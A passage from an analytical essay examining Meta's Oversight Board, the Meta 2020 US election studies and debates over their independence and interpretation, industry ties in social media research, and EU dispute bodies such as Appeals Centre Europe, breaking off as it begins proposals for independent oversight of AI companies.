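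Cost savings cannot be the whole explanation. Abolishing the Board would save Meta the equivalent of about an hour and a half of its revenue each year. Companies do cut small budgets, but usually because they no longer think the spending is worthwhile. A company that only wanted to save money would have quickly let the Board find other clients. Cost also doesn't explain the drop in referrals, since Meta saves very little by sending fewer questions to a board it already pays for.

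Meta's loss of interest explains more of what happened. Facebook announced the Board when public trust in the company was at a low, and by 2026 Meta had less need of it. Nick Clegg, the executive who had championed the Board most loudly, left in 2025. Meta was handing more moderation to automated systems, and it had already made its largest policy change without the Board's advice. Social Media Today attributed the near-withdrawal to changed priorities and shifting views of the problems with social media.

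Zuckerberg may also have changed his mind since 2018, when he wanted experts to decide what to do about difficult posts instead of him. In texts released in a lawsuit in March 2026, he offered to take down posts that threatened staff at DOGE, the government cost-cutting team associated with Musk, or exposed their personal details, according to Tech Brew. Removing threats may well have been right, but the Board was supposed to make this sort of personal intervention less common.

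The May payment is the main evidence against this explanation, since a company with no interest in the Board might have let its money run out. But the payment came eight weeks after the first story about Meta abandoning the Board, and $13 million was a cheap way to avoid more of them. Most likely, Meta had come to value the Board less, and then cut its budget while looking for savings across the company. Meta may have meant the cut as punishment, but that explanation has the least evidence.

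If Meta were punishing the Board, the Board could at least try to offer milder criticism in return for funding, though this would damage its credibility. If Meta has simply lost interest, milder rulings won't bring the money back. The Board would do better to ask Meta to let it take on other clients while it still has two years of funding, because its bargaining position will weaken as that money runs down.

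## Whether company permission and money shape research findings

The Oversight Board needs Meta's money, and academics need Meta's permission to experiment on Facebook's users. In 2020 a group of American academics got that permission for a large project on the presidential election. A company in Meta's position could distort the results, influence which questions researchers ask, or decide which researchers take part. Even a study that reports its findings honestly can therefore have a subject and a team that suit the company.

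### The bargain

Meta researchers and outside academics ran the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics and chose 15 others, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023). Facebook (2020) said when it announced the project that August that the findings would help to shape "the rules of the road for the internet", so the company was paying for evidence that it expected to affect its own regulation.

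The agreement protected the academics' conclusions. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) explains that the lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis and text, Meta could not block any result, and the academics took no pay from the company. They registered their hypotheses and methods before any data were available, which made it hard for anyone to quietly drop an outcome that looked bad for Meta. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* adds that the academics proposed the questions and designs, and that the agreement limited Meta's grounds for rejecting them.

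Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was the project's rapporteur, or official observer. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he said that Meta paid for the research and kept the raw data. The academics could check the code and sometimes watch an analysis over a shared screen, but they never had individual users' records on their own computers. Other academics have gained direct access to such records by becoming temporary employees of a platform. The academics on this project refused to do so because they expected intense scrutiny and wanted to protect their credibility by having no financial tie to Meta.

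### The first four papers

Science and Nature published the first four papers in July 2023. Three of them reported experiments that lasted about three months around the election. Meta placed invitations to take part at the top of users' feeds. A random group of those who agreed got an altered feed, and the rest kept the ordinary one.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that replaced the ranking algorithm on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. People with this feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half. But the change had no significant effect on political knowledge or on affective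 polarization, which is how much more people dislike the other party's supporters than their own.

For *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), researchers hid all reshared posts from some participants. About 194,000 people consented to take part, or 1.3% of those who saw the invitation. Participants without reshared posts saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about current events. Their political opinions did not detectably change.

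Nyhan and colleagues tested the theory that Facebook is an echo chamber. For about half of 23,377 users, they demoted everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. On a typical day, users with the ordinary feed saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources, while users with the altered feed saw 255, including 92 from like-minded sources. The altered feed also contained slightly less uncivil language and less content from accounts that repeatedly posted misinformation. Users reacted more often to the like-minded posts they still saw, which partly offset the change. The researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight outcomes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims.

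The three experiments changed what people saw by very different amounts, as the shares of Facebook posts from each kind of source show:

| Feed | Like-minded sources | Sources with opposing politics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.7% | 20.7% |
| Newest posts first | 48.1% | 18.7% |
| No reshared posts | 51.1% | 19.7% |
| Like-minded sources demoted | 36.2% | 27.9% |

The fourth paper, *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (2023), was an observational study. It compared the political news that 208 million American users could have seen with what they did see and what they clicked on, liked or shared. Liberals and conservatives were further apart at each step, and a large set of news sources had an almost entirely conservative audience. Of the political links that Meta's fact-checkers had rated false, 97% reached more conservatives than liberals, according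 to Inquirer Technology's *Facebook's algorithm not influencing beliefs, study finds*.

This was the least flattering of the four papers for Meta. *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), a letter in Science, challenged it, arguing that the ranking algorithm did not increase partisan segregation overall. Comparing the posts people could have seen with those they did see cannot settle this alone, because people's own habits also affect which posts reach them.

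### Paying people to leave

Another of the project's experiments, which began at the same time as the others, had people stop using Facebook or Instagram altogether. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who were willing to deactivate their accounts for money. A random 27% got $150 to stay off for the six weeks before the election. The rest got $25 to stay off for one week, so the study compares the groups over the other five weeks.

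People who left either platform took less part in politics, and the drop was mainly in online activity. Those who left Facebook knew less about recent news but may have become slightly better at recognising misinformation. Leaving Facebook may also have reduced votes for Donald Trump, but that result did not meet the standard of proof the researchers had set in advance. Effects on turnout, polarization and belief in the election's legitimacy were close to zero.

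The sample was unusual because Facebook invited 10.6 million people, and about 53,000 consented and were willing to leave the platform. The results exclude people who were unwilling to give up Facebook for $150, and they may be the people it affects most.

### What a null effect can show

A null result can be informative if the experiment was big enough to detect a small effect. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more. On a bell-shaped scale, a change of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile of hostility to about the 55th. The result gives reason to doubt that cutting like-minded posts by a third would noticeably calm Americans within three months.

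The deactivation experiment found no statistically significant effect on affective polarization, but a small effect from five weeks off Facebook remains quite possible. The best estimate was that leaving Facebook reduced affective polarization by 0.031 standard deviations, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.062. Tested alone, this result would just have passed the usual threshold for significance. It did not pass after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes, some of which would pass by chance.

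The experiments also changed only a small part of participants' lives. About 7% of what the median user saw on Facebook was political. Participants still had television, friends and other websites, and the experiments took place during a bitter campaign, when most people had already made up their minds. Wagner thought researchers were probably least likely to find a fall in polarization during an election.

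An experiment could also find no effect even if Facebook had done great harm, because the harm may have come from years of earlier use. If Facebook made a man more hostile to the other party between 2012 and 2020, giving him a calmer feed in September 2020 may not undo that by December. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they found no difference between newer and longer-term users. They also point out that, for ethical reasons, they reduced like-minded posts rather than increasing them, and that an increase might have a larger effect.

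Effects on society as a whole are the hardest to detect with randomised experiments. If politicians write angrier speeches because anger spreads well on Facebook, people in both groups hear those speeches, so the difference between the groups is still zero. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues for this kind of reason that randomised trials suit separate individual outcomes but not the polarization of a whole society. The objection would apply equally to experiments without Meta's involvement. The 2020 studies are therefore good evidence that changing the feed is not a quick remedy, but they provide only weak evidence about how social media has affected American politics.

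### The dispute over the headlines

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, drew a broader conclusion in the company's announcement, *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023). He wrote that the experiments added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone" cause harmful polarization or have meaningful effects on political attitudes. He conceded that the questions were "not fully settled", according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*.

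The word "alone" makes the claim about polarization almost impossible to dispute. Wagner said nobody serious had argued that social media was the sole cause, since America was divided long before Facebook existed. In the comment that Inquirer Technology published, Clegg left out "alone" and made a claim about social media in general, which three months of altered feeds on Meta's platforms could not support.

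The journal Science objected to Clegg's interpretation, and Wagner thought the journal was right to. The disagreement was about what the results implied, not whether they were correct. Looking back on the papers in a Science editorial, *Context matters in social media*, Thorp and Vinson (2024) also reported that the chronological feed had not substantially changed political attitudes, but they concluded that the subject was complicated and needed more research.

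One can also read the same papers as evidence of the algorithm's power. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* correctly stresses that changes to ranking altered how much divisive material people saw, but this doesn't show that the material changed their minds. The papers report both stable attitudes, which Meta emphasised, and altered feeds, which its critics emphasised.

Headline writers favored Meta's interpretation of the results. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* quotes Politico's "Facebook doesn't make people more partisan" and a similar line from Axios. Just Security's *The Meta Studies* criticizes the company for a "self-serving distortion of the results" that much of the press repeated.

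The academics had foreseen some of this. They had their own public relations team and refused to meet Meta's. When Meta wanted to publish Clegg's statement before the papers came out, Stroud and Tucker objected strongly and the company waited. Meta had promised not to edit the findings, but it could still summarise them for people who would never read the papers.

### The emergency changes to the feed

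Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) made a more technical criticism in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They pointed out that Facebook had changed its ranking during the chronological-feed experiment. Fearing false claims of voter fraud, the company introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, some of which made untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues had not reported these measures. Their control group was supposed to represent Facebook's normal algorithm, but for part of the experiment that algorithm limited untrustworthy news more than usual.

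Bagchi and colleagues measured the change using Social Science One's data on links. Meta had released the data to outside researchers but had no part in the study. The researchers tracked views of more than a thousand news outlets and found that the share going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. Data from one partnership had thus made it possible to check another. But Facebook had not updated the link data since 2022, so nobody could repeat the study for a later election.

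A rough calculation shows how much the emergency measures might have affected the results. Guess and colleagues found that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the chronological feed's level is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's was about 59. If the measures cut untrustworthy content by 24% throughout the experiment, the normal algorithm's level would have been 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78. If they worked only from election day, they covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and the normal level would have been about 68.

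| Assumption | Score of the normal algorithm | Advantage over the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency measures made no difference | 59 | 41% |
| They worked from election day | 68 | 32% |
| They worked throughout | 78 | 22% |

On these figures, the normal algorithm still filtered out some untrustworthy content, but perhaps only half as much as the paper suggested. The calculation is crude because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. Guess and colleagues counted posts from sources that had repeatedly broken Facebook's misinformation rules, while Bagchi and colleagues used outside ratings of news outlets. Election rumours may also have surged in November, in which case the measures had a larger effect than the 24% figure reflects.

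The criticism matters most for claims that the algorithm protects people from bad information. Kevin Munger, a political scientist, had drawn that conclusion from the original paper, writing on his blog that the algorithm "actively results in" less political content and less clickbait. The criticism matters less for the null result on attitudes, though it could affect that result. The chronological feed had less incivility, which might calm people, and more untrustworthy content, which might inflame them. Compared with the normal algorithm, the increase in untrustworthy content would have been smaller, and there might have been a detectable calming effect.

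Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and that their paper had warned that another ranking system might give different results. They said their overall conclusions stood, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but telling readers that the algorithm changed halfway through would have been much more useful than a general warning.

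Meta said it had been open about the measures. Wagner told Science's editor-in-chief that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the research team had not discussed them much. Nothing suggests that Facebook introduced them to make itself look better in the study, and it had an obvious reason to fear unrest after the election. But the case shows a weakness in registering a study in advance, which commits the researchers to a method but doesn't stop the company from changing what they are measuring. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* notes that the timing and details of such changes remain unclear even to academics working with the platform.

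The project eventually studied the emergency measures. A paper from December 2024 found that views of the most widely shared misinformation fell almost to zero in the two weeks before the election, around the time Facebook was introducing the measures. It also suggests that some measures were working before 3 November, which would increase their overlap with the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues cite claims by some Facebook employees that the company later withdrew the measures to protect its growth. If so, the academics had identified effective measures that Meta had already decided not to keep.

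### "Independence by permission"

Wagner observed about 350 online meetings, spent more than 500 hours on the task and conducted 41 interviews. He concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project was not a model for others because it had achieved "independence by permission". The academics were free within limits that Meta had set and could have set differently.

Wagner's first reason was that the academics depended on Meta to tell them what was possible. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more. For one paper, the academics asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After Science accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used network data, since another team on the project had some. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion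 or a misunderstanding, and the academics had no way to check for themselves.

Meta also limited what the experiments could test. Some academics wanted to invent new feeds that might reduce polarization or help people recognise the truth. Meta allowed only changes that would not create new engineering possibilities, such as hiding reshared posts. Although this limit was reasonable, it meant the project could show that certain existing alternatives had little effect but not whether a better feed was possible.

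The order in which the papers came out was a subtler influence. Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to show small effects, and the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* reports Wagner's view that they pushed to finish those papers first. The order also had an innocent explanation, since experiments are quicker to analyse and top journals favour them, and the academics agreed to it. But the world's press covered the first papers heavily, with headlines about how little Facebook mattered.

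The remaining papers came out slowly. By May 2025, six of the 17 planned papers had appeared in journals and a seventh was in draft. The draft reported that leaving Facebook before the election improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, a small effect but an unfavorable one for Meta. Meta did not suppress the draft, which came out almost two years after the papers that Clegg had celebrated.

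Wagner's evidence also counts in the project's favour. He saw Meta's staff argue openly about methods and lose, because the academics made the final decisions. Several of the academics were long-standing critics of the company. Senior executives were not supposed to see the first results until a few weeks before publication, so they had little chance to press for changes.

### Industry ties across the field

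Meta's involvement in the 2020 studies was public, since its employees' names were on the papers, but much industry funding is harder to see. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared large technology companies' support for academics with the tobacco industry's. They argue that companies use research funding to look socially responsible, influence universities' events and decisions, steer scientists' plans, and find academics receptive to their views. The comparison explains how money might influence a field, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because two industries can use the same methods with very different success.

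Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, tried to count researchers' ties to technology companies. They collected 295 articles about social media from Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals, written by 1,210 authors. For each author, they looked for years in which the person had worked for, received funding from, or published with employees of Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They then applied the journals' rules, which ask authors to disclose ties from the previous three to five years.

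| What they counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Articles with a company employee among the authors | 8% |
| Articles that declared a competing interest | 13% |
| Articles that revealed a company tie anywhere in the text | 20% |
| Articles with at least one tie recent enough to disclose | 49% |

More than half of the articles with a recent tie did not mention it. Among the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that Bak-Coleman and colleagues thought the rules covered.

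The 49% counts every article with at least one author who had an industry tie, so it doesn't measure how many articles industry influenced. A tie can be as slight as having once written a paper with someone at Google. Only 21% of the authors had any tie, but if ties were scattered at random among them, about half of all three-author papers would still include at least one author with a tie. Bak-Coleman and colleagues kept their dataset private because it would identify individuals, which makes it hard for the scientists concerned to dispute how they were classified.

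In another respect the count is probably too low. For journal editors, the researchers could compare public records with CVs, and the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors. Gifts, shares and consulting often leave no public record. The researchers disclosed their own links, including a 2018 Meta grant that named one of them as senior staff but paid him nothing.

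### Results, questions and access

None of this shows that the companies changed any results. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite evidence from other industries that sponsored research tends to favour the sponsor, but they did not test whether social media papers with industry ties reach conclusions more favourable to the companies. The best check is to compare a company's studies with similar ones done outside it.

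The results on well-being agree. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* describes a deactivation experiment during the 2022 French presidential election. It pools the results with earlier studies and estimates that leaving Facebook improved well-being by 0.05 standard deviations, close to the 0.06 in the Meta project. It also confirms that people who left knew less about the news.

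The evidence on political attitudes is less clear. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) reports an experiment that researchers deliberately ran without a company's help. They found an effect where the Meta project had found none. This does not prove that Meta's involvement biased the earlier work, because X is a different platform with a different algorithm, and years had passed. The researchers suspected that first exposure to an algorithm has a lasting effect that switching it off does not remove. If they are right, the 2020 result was accurate, but the academics had tested the effect of switching the algorithm off, which reveals less than the effect of switching it on.

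There is better evidence that companies affect which questions researchers ask. Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted their 295 articles into five topics. Industry ties were unusually common in work on why people share misinformation, which often tests how users respond to false headlines, and unusually rare in work on how the platforms operate. The misinformation group had nearly twice as many papers as the platform group, but each received only half as many academic citations.

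Platform funding can skew a body of research even if every researcher is honest and every paper is correct. If half of ten capable researchers study gullible users, the other half study ranking algorithms, and a platform gives grants only to the first group, that group will hire more assistants and publish more. The journals will then contain more about gullibility than about algorithms. Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't say whether funding changes what scientists study or goes to people already working on topics convenient for the platform, but either would tilt the literature in the same direction.

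The narrow choice of questions can affect the findings. Meta would not let its academic partners design new feeds. Another team, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), used a language model to rerank posts by how much hostility they expressed towards political opponents, and this did change how people felt about the other party. The Meta experiments had changed the order of posts or the politics of their sources, which are much blunter ways of reducing hostility.

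Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up each author's years of company funding and collaboration, and found that the top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the total. Authors with three or more papers in these journals were likely to have a company tie, and those with six or more almost always did. It is unclear whether the ties or the publications came first, since companies may approach people who are already prominent.

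Prominent researchers also edit and review other people's work. Of the articles with an academic editor, 35% had one with a recent company tie, and none of the articles disclosed it. Of the 82 reviewers who chose to be named, 30% had such a tie. Bak-Coleman and colleagues used that rate to estimate that about 80% of the articles had a tie somewhere among authors, editors and reviewers, but the estimate is shaky because it relies on this small, self-selected group. The figure for editors is more reliable, and it means that a scientist who has never taken a company's money may still need approval from an editor who has.

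The 2020 project shows how access can narrow without any intent to exclude critics. Meta worked with scholars who already had links to Social Science One. This saved time but, as Wagner observed, meant that one could see them as vetted in advance. Because the academics refused pay, they also needed universities that could afford to cover their assistants and publicists. Researchers in poorer countries could seldom afford the same safeguard, and Meta has not run a comparable project on a more fragile democracy.

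The DSA's right to access data should help academics whom a company would not have picked, and it may let them check a platform's description of its own algorithm. But the right does not cover experiments, so researchers can still test only the changes to Facebook's feed that Meta agrees to build.

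## Whether these bodies raised public trust or held off regulation

Facebook funded the Oversight Board hoping it would give people confidence in the company's decisions, and many critics thought Facebook also hoped to discourage regulation. Neither hope is evidence that users came to trust the company more or that lawmakers held off on regulating it.

### What users think of expert panels

*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people accept a decision more readily when experts make it. The researchers recruited American Facebook users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept 93 valid responses. Each participant saw four decisions about real Facebook posts. The researchers attributed one each to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a "digital jury" of ordinary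 users, and chose at random whether each decision was to leave the post up or take it down.

The researchers chose the nine posts from 58 that might break Facebook's rules on violence, hate speech or misinformation. A separate group of 56 users helped them find the ones people disagreed about most. After each decision, participants rated five statements from 1 to 5, on matters such as whether the process could be fair and whether Facebook should keep using it. The lowest and highest possible totals were 20 points apart.

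| Comparison | Difference in points | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Experts rated above algorithm | 1.81 | Yes |
| Experts rated above jury | 1.68 | Yes |
| Experts rated above contractors | 1.02 | No |
| Strong agreement with the outcome rated above strong disagreement | About 7.4 | Yes |

Participants rated expert panels as the most legitimate, but whether they agreed with the decision had about four times as large an effect as the biggest difference between processes. On these estimates, someone who strongly agreed with an algorithm's decision would rate it more than five points higher than someone who strongly disagreed with an expert panel's. The experiment did not show that people saw expert panels as more legitimate than contractors, whom Meta already pays to moderate posts. With only 93 participants, it could have missed a real difference of a point.

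Legitimacy is most useful to a company when it persuades people to accept decisions they dislike. Pan and colleagues found no sign that an expert panel was especially good at this. Its small advantage was about the same whether or not participants agreed with the outcome.

Participants also cared less about independence than the Board's designers did. Of those who considered experts the most impartial, 24% mentioned the experts' training and knowledge, while only 8% mentioned their independence. Facebook might therefore have won similar approval with a panel of distinguished employees, without setting up an irrevocable trust.

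Participants trusted juries less than the researchers had expected, and 30% feared that jurors would impose their own views. The chapter *Actually Existing Platform Self-Constraint Up to a Point* argues that platform adjudicators should look more like juries than judges, because they need to know local conditions. People might trust the decisions of such adjudicators less, even if those decisions were better.

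The participants judged invented decisions by an unnamed panel, so the experiment cannot show whether the real Board made anyone trust Meta. Pan and colleagues point out that a company's efforts to build legitimacy work only on people who know about them. Public comments are a rough measure of attention to the Board. Douek reports that it received 9,666 comments on Donald Trump's suspension but only 245 across all its cases in the second half of 2023. Most people who have heard of the Board would never write to it, but the figures suggest that public interest was mainly in Trump.

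Trump's return to social media allows another rough comparison. Meta, Twitter and YouTube all restored his accounts, but only Meta had first put his suspension through a long public review. To Douek, Meta did not seem to get less criticism than the other two, which had acted suddenly and explained little. This is only an impression, and the Board had left the final choice to Meta. Still, it would fit with people caring mainly about the outcome.

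### Recognition by courts, officials and the press

People in authority took the Board more seriously. Israel's Supreme Court cited it as an example of due process in a 2021 case. Adalah, a legal centre for the country's Arab minority, had brought the case against the cyber department of the State Attorney's Office. Meta was not the defendant, so the court did not have to decide whether the company's appeals process was good enough. The citation also does not show that the Board affected the result.

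The United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights wrote approvingly of the Board in an annual report, and a UN expert on minorities sent it comments about hate speech. Instagram removed a music video at the request of London's Metropolitan Police, and the force sent the Board comments arguing its case. The Board, which has no legal authority, disagreed with the police and told Instagram to restore the video.

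Newspapers reported such decisions much as they report court rulings. The Harvard Law Review published a commentary on one of them, and a leading textbook on internet law includes the Trump ruling. Douek sees this as a remarkable change for an institution that many had dismissed as a sham.

Writing to the Board takes little effort and is worth doing for anyone who thinks Meta will follow its decisions. A campaign group can send evidence about a post while believing that Meta has far too much power. Recognition of the Board is therefore weak evidence that the people who wrote to it thought better of Meta.

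Some politicians used the Board's standing against Meta. In its Trump ruling, the Board recommended that the company review its possible role in the false claims of election fraud that led to the Capitol attack, but Meta did not meaningfully do so. In December 2021 Senator Amy Klobuchar and her colleagues criticised Meta for refusing recommendations from "its own Oversight Board". Two House members later used the Board's opinion on cross-check to press for reform. Refusing the Board's advice was more embarrassing for Meta when politicians respected the Board.

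### What Meta told lawmakers

Meta's executives brought up the Board with lawmakers. In 2019, before the Board existed, Mark Zuckerberg held it up as an example for them. At congressional hearings in 2021, he suggested that standards could come from outside bodies, and Monika Bickert, the company's head of content policy, discussed the Board's progress.

As Douek describes them, these statements suggest that Meta wanted laws that resembled the Board. They did not argue that the Board made legislation unnecessary. Kadri (2022), in *Juridical Discourse for Platforms*, goes further, arguing that platforms promote comparisons with courts for their own gain and try to thwart regulation that would serve the public better. Meta had a reason to steer lawmakers towards appeals. A law that requires them adds to its staff costs, but a law against using personal data to target advertising would threaten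 its main source of income.

These bodies did not stop governments from regulating platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act came into force in November 2022 and applied in full from February 2024. Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 requiring platforms to notify users, give reasons and hear appeals. India created government-appointed committees in 2022 to hear complaints about platforms' decisions.

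Many of these rules resemble the Board's procedures. Meta may have had some success in shaping them, but lawmakers could also have taken the idea of appeals from elsewhere. In 2018 the Santa Clara Principles called on platforms to offer appeals, and courts have used them for centuries.

The DSA gives Meta no exemption for having the Board, and the European Commission opened an investigation into the company in April 2024. This suggests that European officials did not accept the Board as a substitute for regulation. Users needed between 11 and 20 clicks to reach Meta's system for reporting illegal posts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). In November 2026 the Commission made Meta's commitment to cut this to two clicks binding.

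The Board's effect on regulation is harder to judge in the United States. Congress has passed nothing like the DSA, and Meta's lobbyists may have found the Board useful there. But the First Amendment limits what Congress can do, and the parties disagree about whether platforms remove too much or too little, so Congress might well have done nothing even without the Board. Showing an effect would require other evidence, such as records of a legislator dropping a bill because of the Board. Douek concludes that the Board did not convince lawmakers that regulating Meta was unnecessary. That conclusion supports Yoshino's claim that the Board delayed no laws, but it cannot rule out a small influence on their content.

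### Europe's dispute bodies

The DSA gives researchers access to data and also gives users in the EU two ways to challenge a moderation decision. They can complain to the platform itself (Article 20) or go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator (Article 21). The platform must deal with that body in good faith but does not have to follow its decision.

Internal complaints account for nearly all the successful challenges. Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). eucrim, a European law journal, reports that about 30% of 165 million complaints succeeded. These reversals cannot all be attributed to the Digital Services Act, because some platforms, including Facebook, already heard appeals.

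*The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that there were eleven certified dispute bodies by September 2026. All were free to users, and the platforms paid the fees regardless of who won. Sullivan and colleagues argue that these fees, which were meant to encourage good decisions, now encourage a large number of decisions. Because filing is free, users have little reason to hold back weak complaints, and the bodies have little reason to discourage them when they earn a fee for each case. Sullivan and colleagues want research on how serious the problem is.

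### Appeals Centre Europe

Appeals Centre Europe began with Meta's money, through a single grant of $15 million from the Oversight Board's trust, according to Compliance Week's *Meta-backed EU appeals body facing conflicts of interest concerns*. The grant was about half the Board's annual cost. The Law Society of Ireland's *Appeals Centre to adjudicate on social-media disputes* reported that the Dublin centre would open with 25 staff under Thomas Hughes, a former director of the Oversight Board.

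The Oversight Board said the centre would rely on fees from platforms once it was running. At the launch, Space Daily reported that the centre would charge companies around €100 a case. It also reported a €5 fee for users, refundable if they won, but users now pay nothing.

The centre's caseload grew quickly. It received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025). Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) reports 43,000 in the year to September 2026 and more than 65,000 since the centre opened. In the cases from that year where it could review the content, the centre overturned the platform's decision about three-quarters of the time.

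Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026, allows a closer comparison with the Oversight Board:

| | Oversight Board, 2024 | Appeals Centre, year to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases people submitted | 558,235 worldwide | More than 24,000 from the EU |
| Decisions | 65 | 10,285 |
| Time to decide | Up to 180 days under the ordinary timetable | 65 days on average |
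| Platforms covered | Meta's | Meta's, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest |
| Must the platform obey? | Yes, by Meta's promise | No |
| Policy recommendations | 48 | None in its decisions |

The centre reviewed the content in only 2,907 of its 10,285 decisions, which is still about 45 times as many decisions as the Board made. It overturned the platform's decision in 59% of these cases. In the other 7,378, or 72% of the total, the platform had not supplied the content, and the centre found for the user by default. Counting the defaults would raise the overturn rate to 88%, but a default shows only that a platform failed to cooperate.

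Neither rate measures how often platforms make mistakes in general, because people choose which decisions to dispute, and campaign groups choose especially carefully. In cases where the centre saw the post, it sided with digiQ, a Slovak group that reports hate speech, 84% of the time.

Users whose Facebook or Instagram accounts had been suspended got the least help. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of their more than 4,600 eligible disputes. In the rest, users could get at best a default decision, which Meta was free to ignore.

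Winning a full review often brought no better result. Three campaign groups, including digiQ, obtained more than 1,000 decisions about posts that platforms had left up, but the centre knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. Platforms did comply in other cases. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 about the removal of an artistic nude, and Facebook restored it in March 2026.

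By contrast, Meta has carried out every binding Oversight Board ruling, according to Yoshino. On this point a voluntary promise has worked better than the law, though the law required less and the promise covered only about 200 decisions in six years. Meta might have been less willing to make the same promise for thousands of disputes a year.

Chu argues that the European bodies have a better claim to legitimacy than the Board because they must meet outside certification requirements. This is a good argument about who should judge platforms, but a user whose post stays down may not find the certified body more legitimate. The centre receives complaints every week from people who feel let down. Chu also recommends that the European bodies copy the Board's policy recommendations, which would help if the same mistake recurs.

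The centre's origins could bias its decisions, since it judges Meta's competitors as well as Meta. Its results show no consistent favouritism. In disputes over posts that platforms had left up, it overturned Instagram's decisions 71% of the time, TikTok's 63%, Facebook's 55% and YouTube's 53%. In disputes over removals, it overturned 55% of Facebook's decisions, 49% of TikTok's and 47% of Instagram's. These comparisons are not a full test of bias, because the platforms may have faced different kinds of complaint.

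The centre's fees may be a bigger worry than its founding grant. At the launch price, 10,285 decisions would bring in about €1 million, even if platforms pay for default decisions. That would fall well short of the salaries of the 40 people the centre had planned to employ by mid-2025. Unlike the Oversight Board, which depends on Meta renewing its funding, the centre needs a steady supply of disputes.

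The $15 million grant does not fit easily with the claim that Meta funded the Board to hold off regulation. Meta agreed to the change in the trust's purpose that allowed such grants, and the money helped put a European law into practice. But Meta gave up little by cooperating, because the law was already in place, other bodies could have heard the disputes, and Meta could refuse to follow their decisions.

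### Why other platforms did not copy the Board

No other large platform has set up a board like Meta's or joined the existing one. Drawing on conversations with people at several of the companies, Klonick said on the podcast with Frazier and colleagues that this was because the companies were not "hemorrhaging, like reputationally, the way Meta is".

Her account suggests that companies create these boards to gain legitimacy. If platforms valued outside judgement mainly because it improved their decisions, some would have wanted a board even without a scandal. But her account is evidence only about the companies' motives.

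The other platforms' refusal is also weak evidence against the harshest critics' claims. If a board greatly raised public trust in a company and barely restrained it, more companies should have wanted one. Those that declined may have expected a board to cause them real trouble, or doubted that it would improve their reputations much. Klonick's conversations suggest that they saw too little benefit, but she did not say how they had assessed the drawbacks.

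Yoshino gave different reasons for the failure to recruit companies to the existing Board. He had hoped his contacts at Google, LinkedIn and PayPal might help, but "one door slammed in our face after another". He came to think that competitors saw the Board as controlled by Meta, worried about confidential information, and did not want to join a project for which Meta would get the credit. They could also read its published opinions for free.

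Yoshino said that if the Board were starting now, he would want many platforms to pay for it from the beginning. That would have made it less dependent on Meta, but in 2018 the other companies did not think they needed such a board.

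## What the record implies for AI developers

Members of the Oversight Board spent much of 2026 urging AI companies to set up outside oversight before a disaster forces them to. In their July essay, Yoshino and Lemos propose independent bodies that would rule on an AI company's decisions and publish their reasons. They want each body to have at least:

- funding that the company cannot take back
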